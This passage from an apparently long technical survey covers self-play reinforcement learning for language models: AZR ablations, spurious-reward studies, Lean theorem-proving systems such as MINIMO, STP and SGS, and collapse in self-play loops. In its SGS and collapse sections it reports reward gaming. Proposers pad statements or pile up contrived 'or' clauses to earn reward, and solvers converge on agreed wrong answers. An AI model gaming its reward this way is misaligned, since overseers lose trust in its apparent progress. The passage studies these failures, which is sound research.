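| No earlier programs shown to the proposer | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

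Training the proposer accounts for only 1.4 of the 7.0 points that AZR gains. The other 5.6 remain when the proposer is prompted to write tasks but not rewarded for writing good ones. This is a weak result for the learnability reward, the most distinctive part of the design. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learning both roles at once may interfere with learning either. Showing the proposer earlier programs matters more than training it, perhaps because it keeps the tasks varied. Starting the task stores with human-written LeetCode exercises led to lower maths scores than starting them with the model's own programs.

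Training on deduction tasks alone produces half of the total gain. If just tracing what programs do improves competition maths, the training may be drawing out mathematics that the model had already learned in pretraining. The same may be true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in general.

### Success over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RLVR by giving them many attempts at each problem. (Several of them also worked on *Absolute Zero*.) Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, then

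$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - q)^k$$

Suppose a base model (the model before RLVR) solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RLVR, it solves one of them 60% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 5% to 30%. With 64 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 96% to 50%, because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem.

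Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal across several model families and training algorithms, on maths, coding and visual problems. Trained models were better at $k = 1$, but base models overtook them when $k$ was large. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher could add new ones. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what RLVR can achieve.

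*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly under greedy decoding but correctly after reinforcement learning. The base model succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts at these problems and solved every one within 64 attempts.

When answers are short numbers, a lucky guess counts as a success, so these results can overstate the ability of any model that gets many attempts. It also means little to say that a solution was "already there" without saying how rare it was. An untrained Go network gives some probability to every legal move, so with enough games it would play a brilliant one by accident, but nobody thinks AlphaGo Zero's training only drew out skill already present in its random parameters. Sixty-four attempts is very few by comparison, so "drawing out" does seem the right description for these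 29 problems.

However, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which models trained with reinforcement learning produced solutions absent from the base model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short training mostly improves formatting, while sustained training adds a modest real gain in reasoning.

*Select and Improve* (2026) tested the question under controlled conditions. The researchers first taught models to solve problems by reasoning forwards, by reasoning backwards, or by picking one of the two at random. Reinforcement learning then taught the models that picked at random to choose the method that suited the problem. Models that knew only one method never found the other, but they did learn to apply the one they knew to longer problems. They extended their roughly 80% accuracy on problems of two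 to five steps to problems of six to nine steps. Accuracy then levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning.

### Rewards that carry no information

If RLVR mainly draws out existing abilities, it might work even when the rewards are wrong. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by changing only what earned a reward.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
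|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing, as a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The effect hardly appeared outside the Qwen family. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly showed no improvement or got worse with spurious rewards.

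Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python in its reasoning without being able to run it. Before training, 65% of its answers on MATH-500 contained Python, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random and other spurious rewards raised the share to about 90% or more. This increase can't explain the whole effect, because if accuracy within each group stayed the same, a 90% share would raise the score by about 8 points, and even a 100% share would add only 11.5.

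In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain how random rewards can push a model in a particular direction. Clipping is a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far an update can change the probability of a word. Suppose the limit is 20%. A word with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but a word with probability 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities stop at 1. Random pushes up and down therefore don't cancel out, and words that were already likely become more likely. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar drift in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO, the common group-based algorithm for RLVR, favoured whichever action was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE didn't. AZR's update includes clipping, so it could have the same bias.

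This explanation is disputed. Gupta and Joshi cite work that found the clipping bias too small to provide a training signal, and that obtained gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads its probabilities. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on two types of task, although Llama almost never reasons in code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) ran random-reward training on checkpoints from different stages of a model's pretraining. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards, and later ones improved only with correct rewards. Some checkpoints from mid-training, a still later stage, reached high accuracy with random rewards. This fits the view that random rewards can only bring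 out what a model has already learned.

### Contaminated benchmarks and low baselines

The models may have already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

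*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) checked the gains on RandomCalculation, a set of freshly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards improved scores steadily, and they could lift the model above the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. This suggests that the gains from random rewards are an artefact of old benchmarks, and that accurate rewards can teach a model something. The results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, are similar. Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than correct ones changed scores there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and that correct rewards did clearly better.

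Some reported gains may also come from underestimating the untrained model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting models than official evaluations did. In several cases the trained model scored worse than the correctly tested original. Shao and colleagues' own follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, shows that such scores are sensitive to the prompt, since an irrelevant one raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training.

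The two main papers disagree about this model too. Its MATH-500 score before training is 49.4 by Shao and colleagues' figures and 64.2 by Zhao and colleagues'. Training with random rewards raised the score to 70.8, which would be a gain of only 6.6 points over the higher baseline.

Where a model writes its answer can affect its score as much as the prompt does. Zongye Lyu's *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) regraded the outputs of four pairs of 7B models, each a base model and a version trained from it with RLVR, accepting an answer wherever the model clearly stated it. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the trained models' average gain over their base models fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. The original graders looked mainly for a boxed answer, and training had taught the models to box theirs. Lyu found almost no effect on free-form maths problems, where both versions already boxed their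 answers, or in a 32B model trained with another recipe.

### What this implies for AZR

Contamination can't explain all of AZR's gains. On AIME 2025, the four Qwen models with 7B or 14B parameters got 3 of 120 answers right between them before AZR training and 19 after. The numbers are small and all four models attempted the same 30 problems, but the models can't have memorised the answers. AZR also improved Llama a little, which spurious rewards rarely do.

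Other results suggest that the models already had most of their mathematical ability and that different kinds of training made it usable. Coder began 3.6 points behind the general model in maths and finished 0.7 ahead, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that skill at code amplifies reasoning. But the two models finished with similar scores, 39.1 and 38.4, and Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the general model scores nearly the same, 37.0, after an entirely different kind of training. The small contribution from training the proposer also fits this explanation.

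Running AZR with random rewards instead of rewards based on the executor's checks, and comparing the models over many attempts before and after training, would help to show where the gains come from. Zhao and colleagues did neither. On the present evidence, AZR probably makes existing abilities much more reliable and adds a little to them. This is useful, but far less than the improvement AlphaGo Zero made after starting from random moves.

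## Self-play with proof checkers

AZR's executor shows what a program returns for particular inputs. A theorem usually covers infinitely many cases, so establishing it requires a proof rather than test runs. Since 2024, several research groups have trained models to propose theorems and prove them, with a proof checker as the verifier.

### What Lean checks

Lean, the checker that most of this work uses, reads a statement and a proof written in its own formal language. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, train on statements like this one, to which the last line adds a proof:

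```lean
theorem lean_workbook_36081 (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) :
    1 + x^2 ≤ (1 + x)^2 := by
  nlinarith [hx.1]
```

The statement is that $1 + x^2 \le (1 + x)^2$ for every real number $x$ from 0 to 1. The last line is a command for Lean to derive this by arithmetic from $x \ge 0$. The derivation works because the right-hand side expands to $1 + 2x + x^2$, which is the left-hand side plus $2x$, and $2x$ is at least 0. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions, the stated assumptions or theorems it has already checked.

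A proof checker is the closest thing in mathematics to the scoring rule of Go. Its verdict is exact and doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the argument convincing. But in early tests, Dong and Ma found that checking the proofs took about twice as long as generating them, so they gave extra weight to proofs that Lean could check quickly.

Proving theorems also differs from playing Go in ways that make self-play harder. The OpenAI paper *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* points out that a prover has infinitely many possible next steps, because it may have to invent a formula or an intermediate result. A prover also has no well-matched opponent, and its failure to prove a statement that is too hard for it doesn't show that the statement is false.

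*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) notes that Go has a fixed starting position, whereas in mathematics somebody has to choose which statement to work on. Lean can't help with this choice, because it accepts a proof of $0 = 0$ just as it accepts a proof of a deep theorem.

Lean also cannot detect translation errors. Suppose a translator omits the assumption about $x$ in the example. The statement is then false, since at $x = -1$ the left-hand side is 2 and the right-hand side is 0. Lean will correctly reject every proof, and the training data will contain an impossible problem that looks like a hard one. If the translator instead keeps the existing assumptions and adds $x < 0$, the assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion.

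### Starting from the axioms

Poesia and colleagues built MINIMO, which comes closer than any other system here to starting from scratch as AlphaGo Zero did. A small language model with random parameters receives only the axioms of one area of mathematics (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory). The same network proposes statements and supplies the move probabilities and values that guide MCTS in looking for their proofs.

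A random network would rarely write a well-formed statement on its own, so at each step a program works out which symbols could legally come next, and the network chooses among them. The resulting statement is always well formed but may be false. The search could prove only 10–20% of the statements in the first batches.

Poesia and colleagues use hindsight relabelling to learn from failed proof searches. Suppose the network proposes $2 + 1 = 0$. The search can't prove it, but it may derive $2 + 1 = 3$ while trying. MINIMO keeps that derivation as a proof of $2 + 1 = 3$, and a single search can produce hundreds of new true statements this way. Without relabelling, the network ended up proposing only easy statements.

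The system measures difficulty by the probability the current network assigns to a proof's steps. It labels the least probable 10% of proofs "hard" and the most probable half "trivial". The network learns to write statements for a given label, so the researchers can ask it for hard ones. As the network improves, a proof must be more unusual to be labeled "hard".

Over five rounds of 200 proposals each, the proofs became longer in all three areas.

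| Area | Average steps, first round | Average steps, last round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

MINIMO also got better at proving theorems that people had chosen, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean, although it never trained on them. Only the final network proved that $(n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1$ for all natural numbers, which requires induction on the right variable. The results are elementary, but MINIMO reached them without any human proofs.

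The statements themselves were less impressive. In group theory, the one with the longest proof in the last round was that for any element $g$, if $e = (g^{-1})^2$, then

$$e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$$

Here $e$ is the identity, the element that changes nothing when multiplied with another. Replacing $(g^{-1})^2$ by $e$ leaves only products of $e$ with itself, so the statement reduces to $e = e$. Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that MINIMO mostly found harder statements by making them longer and more complicated, which they attribute to its fixed library. Mathematicians reuse earlier theorems as lemmas, but MINIMO starts every proof from the axioms, and proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer. This puts deep theorems out of reach, so the easy way for MINIMO to find harder statements is to pad them.

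### Building on solved statements

Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover, or STP, starts from a language model that can already write Lean proofs. They aim to prove as many statements as possible in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 problems translated from ordinary mathematical language.

Without self-play, models are usually trained by a simple form of expert iteration, in which the model trains on its own proofs that pass the checker. The model soon runs out of successes to train on. At one point in a run with Isabelle, another proof checker, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements were correct, or about one in 19,000. Invented statements helped because the model could prove at least 47% of them.

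STP's proposer, which Dong and Ma call a conjecturer, reads a statement that the model has already proved, the proof, and a lemma that the proof uses. It then writes a related statement. From the inequality above, it produced

$$(1 + x)^{2n} \ge 1 + x^n$$

for every whole number $n \ge 1$ and the same range of $x$. This is harder to prove but yields to the same technique of expanding the powers.

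The solver attempts each proposal 32 times. Instead of giving a graded learnability reward like AZR's, Dong and Ma select the best proposals and train the proposer to write more like them. They apply four tests or adjustments:

1. Between one and eight of the 32 proofs must be correct, so the solver can prove the statement but usually doesn't.
2. A correct proof must use the lemma that the proposer saw.
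3. An "elegancy filter" divides the length of the shortest proof by the length of the statement, and drops the fifth of the proposals with the lowest ratios. This removes long statements with short proofs.
4. The remaining proposals get weights that bring their mix of topics closer to that of the unproved LeanWorkbook statements.

The filter uses character counts as a proxy for elegance. It would catch some padded statements but miss those that also need long proofs.

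After 48 rounds and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The previous best was 13.2%, but it came from a different system, so the comparison overstates what self-play adds. Expert iteration still fell well behind STP when Dong and Ma ran it from the same starting model with the same number of attempts. On miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems, STP solved 65.0% with 3,200 attempts per problem. The same starting model, after further reinforcement learning by its developer, DeepSeek, solved 54.9%.

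STP may have proved many of the provable statements. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 16 were accurate translations but only seven of the 20 could be proved. At least nine therefore accurately translated faulty problems, such as ones that lacked a necessary assumption. From this sample, they estimate that the most any system could prove is between 38.7% and 68.5% of LeanWorkbook.

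*LeanConjecturer* (2025) criticises STP because its proposals tend to narrow to a few topics even when the starting statements are varied, and because training is unstable when the data keeps changing. Dong and Ma had anticipated both problems. The topic weights address the first, and to address the second, after self-play they retrained the original model on its initial examples and the harder proofs they had collected.

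### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), this was the first medal-level result by an AI system, equivalent to a silver medal. The computation took several days, while human contestants have nine hours.

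The same briefing describes AlphaProof's millions of training problems as self-formulated. Dong and Ma write more specifically that the system translated statements from ordinary language into formal language and then learned to prove them. People had therefore written many of the underlying problems, whereas in AZR and MINIMO the model invents its tasks.

AlphaProof comes closer to self-play when it works on a particular hard problem. It keeps training on variants of the problem while it tries to solve the original. Bailey and colleagues explain that a fixed Gemini model writes these variants. Because this proposer doesn't learn, it can't learn to exploit a reward, but it also can't adjust its problems as the solver improves.

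### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues published Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) in April 2026. It trains the proposer as well as the solver, and adds a third role, the **Guide**, to supervise the proposer. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. The solver and the proposer then train separately, while the Guide stays fixed.

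The goal is to solve as many as possible of the 3,323 Lean problems that remained after GPT-5 mini's filtering. Before that step, Bailey and colleagues had used another prover to try to prove each candidate problem and its negation. If it proved the negation, they removed the original problem as false. This uses the checker to find some badly posed problems, but only those simple enough for the prover to refute.

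Each round goes as follows:

1. For every target problem that the solver has never solved, the proposer writes one simpler statement that should help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every proposed statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each proposed statement for relevance to its target and for clarity.
4. The solver trains on correct proofs of the problems it solved in at most half of its attempts.
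5. The proposer trains on a reward that combines the solver's success rate with the Guide's score.

The proposer's reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

If $s$ is the solver's success rate, $R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1 - s$, as in AZR. It is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the statement is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The Guide's score is

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\; \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big)$$

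Relevance runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement has assumptions that its proof doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to 0.

Here are four possible proposals, none of them among the easiest 30%.

| Proposal | Solved | $R_{\text{solve}}$ | Relevance | Complexity | $R_{\text{guide}}$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
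| A lemma that would help prove the target | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| A clean statement from the same field, no direct help | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4.4 |
| A relevant statement with many "or" clauses | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of the target | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Because the two parts are multiplied, a zero on either makes the total zero. Relevance still has limited influence. Any statement with a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions gets at least 3 of the 8 possible points, and in the table a hard statement of little direct use scores higher than a helpful lemma of moderate difficulty.

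### What SGS achieved

Bailey and colleagues count a problem as solved if the solver has ever proved it during training. To estimate where each method would level off, they fit an S-shaped curve to this share:

$$S(C) = S_0 + \frac{A - S_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the number of attempts, $S_0$ is the share solved at the start, and $A$ is the asymptotic solve rate, which the share approaches as $C$ grows. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of attempts needed to reach half the eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. By this estimate, SGS would level off at 67.1%, which Bailey and colleagues report as 7% higher than reinforcement learning alone. SGS passed the estimated limit of reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, so the advantage doesn't depend only on extrapolating its own curve. It also overtook STP after about a million attempts.

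After 200 rounds, the 7B model had solved more of the problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B did with four attempts at each, although the larger model is almost a hundred times its size. The 7B model had made 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes. The result shows that a small model can make a lot of progress on a fixed set of problems through repeated attempts and training, but it doesn't show that the 7B model is the better prover in general.

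Reinforcement learning alone left 1,346 of the problems unsolved after 4 million attempts, and SGS solved almost 10% of these after 8 million. The comparison favours SGS because it allows SGS twice as many attempts and counts only problems that reinforcement learning failed to solve. Still, the roughly 130 new proofs are real progress, because Lean checked every one.

The solver's training method also mattered. With CISPO, a group-based method of the kind common in RLVR, the solver's output soon varied little between attempts, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it couldn't learn, and SGS did no better than CISPO without a proposer.

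### What happened without the Guide

Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of SGS to see which ones it needed.

| Version | Proposer sees an unsolved target | Guide | Proposer trains | Estimated limit or ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Yes | 65.5% |
| Fixed proposer | Yes | No | No | Below "no Guide", above reinforcement learning alone |
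| No targets shown | No | No | Yes | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

Without the Guide, the proposer began to produce many more provable statements after about 4 million attempts. The solver didn't solve more targets, though the extra statements should have given it more to learn from. The extra statements were the contrived "or" statements, which grew to over 80% of the total, compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as in the targets.

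Such statements could earn a reward because the solver needs to prove only one clause of "A or B or C". If just one is provable and the solver often picks the wrong one, its success rate will be low but above zero, which the proposer's reward favours. The solver may have learned only to sort through a list of clauses.

With the Guide, the statements stayed close to the targets in length and form. For a problem about a triangle, the proposer wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths. This is useful because a proof of the original can treat each possible order as a separate case.

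Removing the Guide changed the statements considerably but lowered the estimated limit by only 1.6 percentage points, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1. SGS was also ahead of the version without the Guide at every point in training, so the benefit is probably real. Showing the proposer an unsolved target made a bigger difference. A proposer with neither a target nor a Guide wrote many difficult statements, but they did not help solve the targets.

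The fixed proposer resembles AlphaProof's. Its statements didn't degenerate, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write, and fewer and fewer of its statements remained useful for training.

### Who chooses what to prove

Although Lean could check proofs without human judgment, the choice of what to practise still depended on it. Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's rubric during a long trial run, in which they read the proposed problems, looked for flaws and changed the instructions to penalise them. They also fine-tuned the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model followed the required format only 54.7% of the time.

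Keeping these two decisions separate limits the damage from a bad judgment. If the Guide scores a useless statement too highly, the solver wastes some attempts, but every proof it trains on is still valid. If a learned model judged the proofs too, it could reward the solver for invalid proofs that look right.

The proposer could still learn to exploit the Guide, since it trains on the Guide's scores, but there was little sign of this in 200 rounds. The scores stayed high, and the statements stayed a normal length, with few "or" clauses. These measures might miss some other kind of useless statement, though, because the rubric directly penalises complicated conclusions. The solver also kept solving new targets, which is more reassuring.

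Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of stepping stone that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to favour statements whose targets the solver proved soon afterwards. Lean's verdicts would then correct the Guide's judgements, much as outside results corrected the scoring criteria in Lyu and colleagues' recursive agents.

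*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards individual proof steps instead of only the finished proof, which could let a solver learn from failed attempts. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a loop of proposing and proving that rediscovered a research-level theorem, but leaves generating deeper statements to future work.

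Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, try to define mathematically what a good proposer should do. They picture all theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if every prover of a given type has nearly the same chance of proving either. A simple proposer moves at random from theorems the solver can prove to their neighbours. Chen and Li prove that the number of provable theorems then grows exponentially with the number of rounds, provided that the network is well connected. In the simplest case, this means that for some constant $\kappa$, every finite set of theorems $A$ satisfies

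$$\kappa\,|\partial A| \ge \deg(A)$$

where $|\partial A|$ counts the links that lead out of the set and $\deg(A)$ is the total number of links at its members. If theorems formed a single chain, a solver could gain only one at each end per round, and the condition would fail. If each theorem led to two new ones, the number could double every round. The result also assumes that the proposer can find a theorem's neighbours efficiently and that a solver trained on a sample of theorems can prove most others of the same kind. Nobody knows how well real mathematics fits these assumptions.

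Chen and Li point out that the number of theorems a solver can prove could grow exponentially through ever more complicated arithmetic alone. They therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of those the solver can prove. A solver whose theorems all lie in a single cluster will have fewer new ones within reach than a solver that can prove equally many theorems spread more widely. They suggest choosing statements that increase this number, which a program could estimate from a learned map of theorems instead of asking a judge about elegance. This would favour variety, but somebody would still have to decide which parts of mathematics are worth reaching.

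## Why self-play loops collapse and what keeps them stable

Self-play often improves a model for a while, but then real performance stalls or falls while the model keeps earning reward or the loop runs out of useful tasks. Researchers call this **collapse**. The usual remedy is to change the reward, as Bailey and colleagues did when they added a Guide to stop their proposer from drifting towards convoluted theorems. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the **gate**, which filters proposed tasks before they enter the training pool, matters more than the reward.

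### Separating the gate from the reward

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, in a loop much like that of the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR). As in AZR, one model both proposes and solves the tasks, but the only kind of task is deduction, in which the solver predicts a program's output. The solver answers each question 16 times.

The researchers varied the gate and the two rewards separately:

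- With the gate on, a program must give the same output in two runs, as in AZR's validity checks. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format enters the pool.
- A **grounded** reward for the solver compares each answer with the executor's output. The intrinsic reward is the share of the 16 answers that match, so an answer that appears ten times earns 10/16 whether or not it is right.
- The proposer earns one minus the solver's success rate over eight further attempts. In the grounded version, success means matching the executor's output. In the intrinsic version, it means matching the output that the proposer claimed its program would give.

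These choices allow eight combinations, and Pu and colleagues ran seven. (The missing one has the gate on, an intrinsic proposer and a grounded solver.)

They then repeated all seven in a small language they designed, to check that the results didn't depend on the quirks of Python. The language has 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else, and two whole-number variables. For example, `MAX(ADD(x, 2), y)` gives 5 when x is 3 and y is 4. Every expression either fails or gives one whole number. The model had never seen the language in pretraining.

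### Training with and without the gate

Before training, the model correctly predicted about 14% of the outputs in the Python test. With the gate on, it reached 71% when the executor's output determined both rewards, and 67% in both runs that rewarded the solver only for agreeing with itself. With the gate off, all four combinations ended below 1%. The gated runs also improved at finding inputs and writing code, two tasks they hadn't trained on, while the ungated runs got worse at both.

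The solver reached 67% even though its reward didn't depend on whether its answers were right: the executor had removed the invalid programs, but its outputs weren't used in the reward. Probably the model could already trace many simple programs, so its most common answer was usually correct, and rewarding agreement with that answer made the model more reliable.

In the small language, the untrained model scored about 53%, and the gated runs reached 60% to 63%. Without the gate, the two solvers graded against true outputs stayed near their starting point, at 50% and 58%, while the two rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. With only 150 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gains could be partly luck, but the two falls are too large to be explained by luck.

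Pu and colleagues report one run for each combination, on one 4B model. The difference between gated and ungated runs in Python is too large and consistent for chance to plausibly explain, but small differences between individual runs mean little.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

The ungated runs collapsed in two ways. One occurred in both languages, in solvers rewarded for agreement. Suppose a program's correct output is 12, and the solver answers 7 nine times, 12 five times, and two other numbers once each. Each answer's reward is the share of the 16 answers that match it, so each 7 earns 9/16, or 0.56, and each 12 earns 5/16, or 0.31. The average reward is 0.42, so the update makes 7 more likely and 12 less likely. Eventually all 16 answers are 7. Each then earns the maximum reward of 1, so none is above average and the solver stops learning from the question.

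A solver that answered 0 to every question would also earn the full agreement reward. To measure this failure, Pu and colleagues subtracted the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. In both ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver almost always agreed with itself and was almost always wrong.

Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on false answers, invalid tasks earned higher agreement rewards than valid ones, so low rewards did not limit the influence of invalid tasks on training.

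### Filling the pool with ambiguous programs

Without the gate, solvers graded against the executor's output collapsed only in Python, where the training pool filled with programs that had no single right answer. Some depended on the order in which Python happened to store a set, and others on how it displayed decimal numbers or on side effects, so the executor could mark a good answer wrong. These solvers didn't need a gate in the small language because such programs can't be written in it.

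Ambiguous programs explain why the solvers stopped learning. They explain less clearly why accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%, because a reward that carries no information should leave a model roughly where it started. One model plays both roles, so training it to propose strange programs may also have made it a worse solver. Runs with separate parameters for each role could test this, but they are missing.

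### Why a better-informed proposer made things worse

When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, a proposer that learned from true outputs led to collapse in fewer steps than one that relied on its own claims, even though learning from true outputs sounds safer. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

Their explanation is that a proposer with access to the truth learns to write clean, well-structured programs, and that the solver's answers converge faster on such programs. Because the solver's own reward never uses the true answers, it only reaches a false consensus sooner. With the gate on, training with the same pair of rewards was stable and reached 67%.

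This is the least secure of Pu and colleagues' findings. They also say that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which is hard to reconcile with clean tasks leading to it fastest. In the small language, the run with the better-informed proposer ended at 38% and the other at 18%. In Python, both runs ended near zero, and a difference in speed between two single runs could be chance.

### Admitting some invalid tasks

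Pu and colleagues tested how strict the gate must be by letting a fixed share of invalid tasks through at random, with intrinsic rewards for both roles. Accuracy at predicting outputs was 67.4% with a strict gate, 65.1% with 20% of invalid tasks admitted, and 0.4% with 40% admitted.

The training signal deteriorated much earlier. Admitting just 5% raised the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy hardly changed. A broader test that included other kinds of task would also have been misleading. At 40%, the score on it was still 32.9%, slightly above the starting 31.3%, although the model could no longer do the task it was training on.

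Pu and colleagues also tried loosening the gate after training had settled, keeping it strict for 150 steps and then admitting 5% of invalid tasks. This run performed about as well as the strictly gated one until step 400, but at step 500 it scored 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the strict run. Some of this difference is probably ordinary variation between runs, since admitting 5% from the beginning had barely hurt performance.

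### Noisy verifiers on fixed tasks

When people choose the tasks in advance, random verifier errors mainly slow training down, as long as the verifier accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when $J$, the first share minus the second, is zero, training favours neither kind of answer. When $J$ is negative, a wrong answer earns more on average than a right one, and wrong answers take over. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced the boundary at zero.

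*An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, reaches a similar conclusion. According to Pu and colleagues, training with up to 15% of the labels wrong achieved most of the performance of training with clean labels.

If trainers know a verifier's error rates, they can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an adjusted reward whose average equals the reward from a perfect verifier. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, the reward for an accepted answer should be 1.5 instead of 1, and the reward for a rejected one about −0.17 instead of 0. A right answer then receives $0.7 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 0.17 \approx 1$ on average, and a wrong one receives 0. A second correction needs only the share of right answers that the verifier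 rejects, which trainers can estimate during training by rechecking some rejected answers.

Pu and colleagues calculate that a gate that admits every valid task and 40% of invalid ones has a $J$ of 0.6, far above zero, yet training collapsed. This doesn't contradict Rad and colleagues, who apply $J$ to verdicts on answers, whereas Pu and colleagues apply it to the admission of tasks. The solvers in Pu and colleagues' leak experiment also learned from agreement instead of a noisy verifier. Still, there is good reason to expect errors to do more damage in self-play.

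### Why errors compound in self-play

With fixed tasks, the share of bad questions stays the same however the model changes. In self-play, the proposer can learn to write more of them. If a share $b$ of its proposals are invalid and the gate admits a share $\varepsilon$ of those, then the invalid share of what enters the pool is

$$\frac{\varepsilon b}{1 - b + \varepsilon b}$$

assuming that the gate admits all the valid ones.

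| Invalid share of proposals | Invalid share of new tasks, 20% leak | Invalid share of new tasks, 40% leak |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 17% | 29% |
| 80% | 44% | 62% |
| 95% | 79% | 88% |

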